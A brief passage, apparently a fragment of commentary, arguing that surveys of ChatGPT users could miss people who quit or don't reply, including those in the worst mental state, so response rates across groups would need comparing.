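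Surveys would miss people who stop using ChatGPT or don't reply, and people in the worst mental state may be the least likely to answer. OpenAI would therefore need to compare the groups' response rates as well as their answers.
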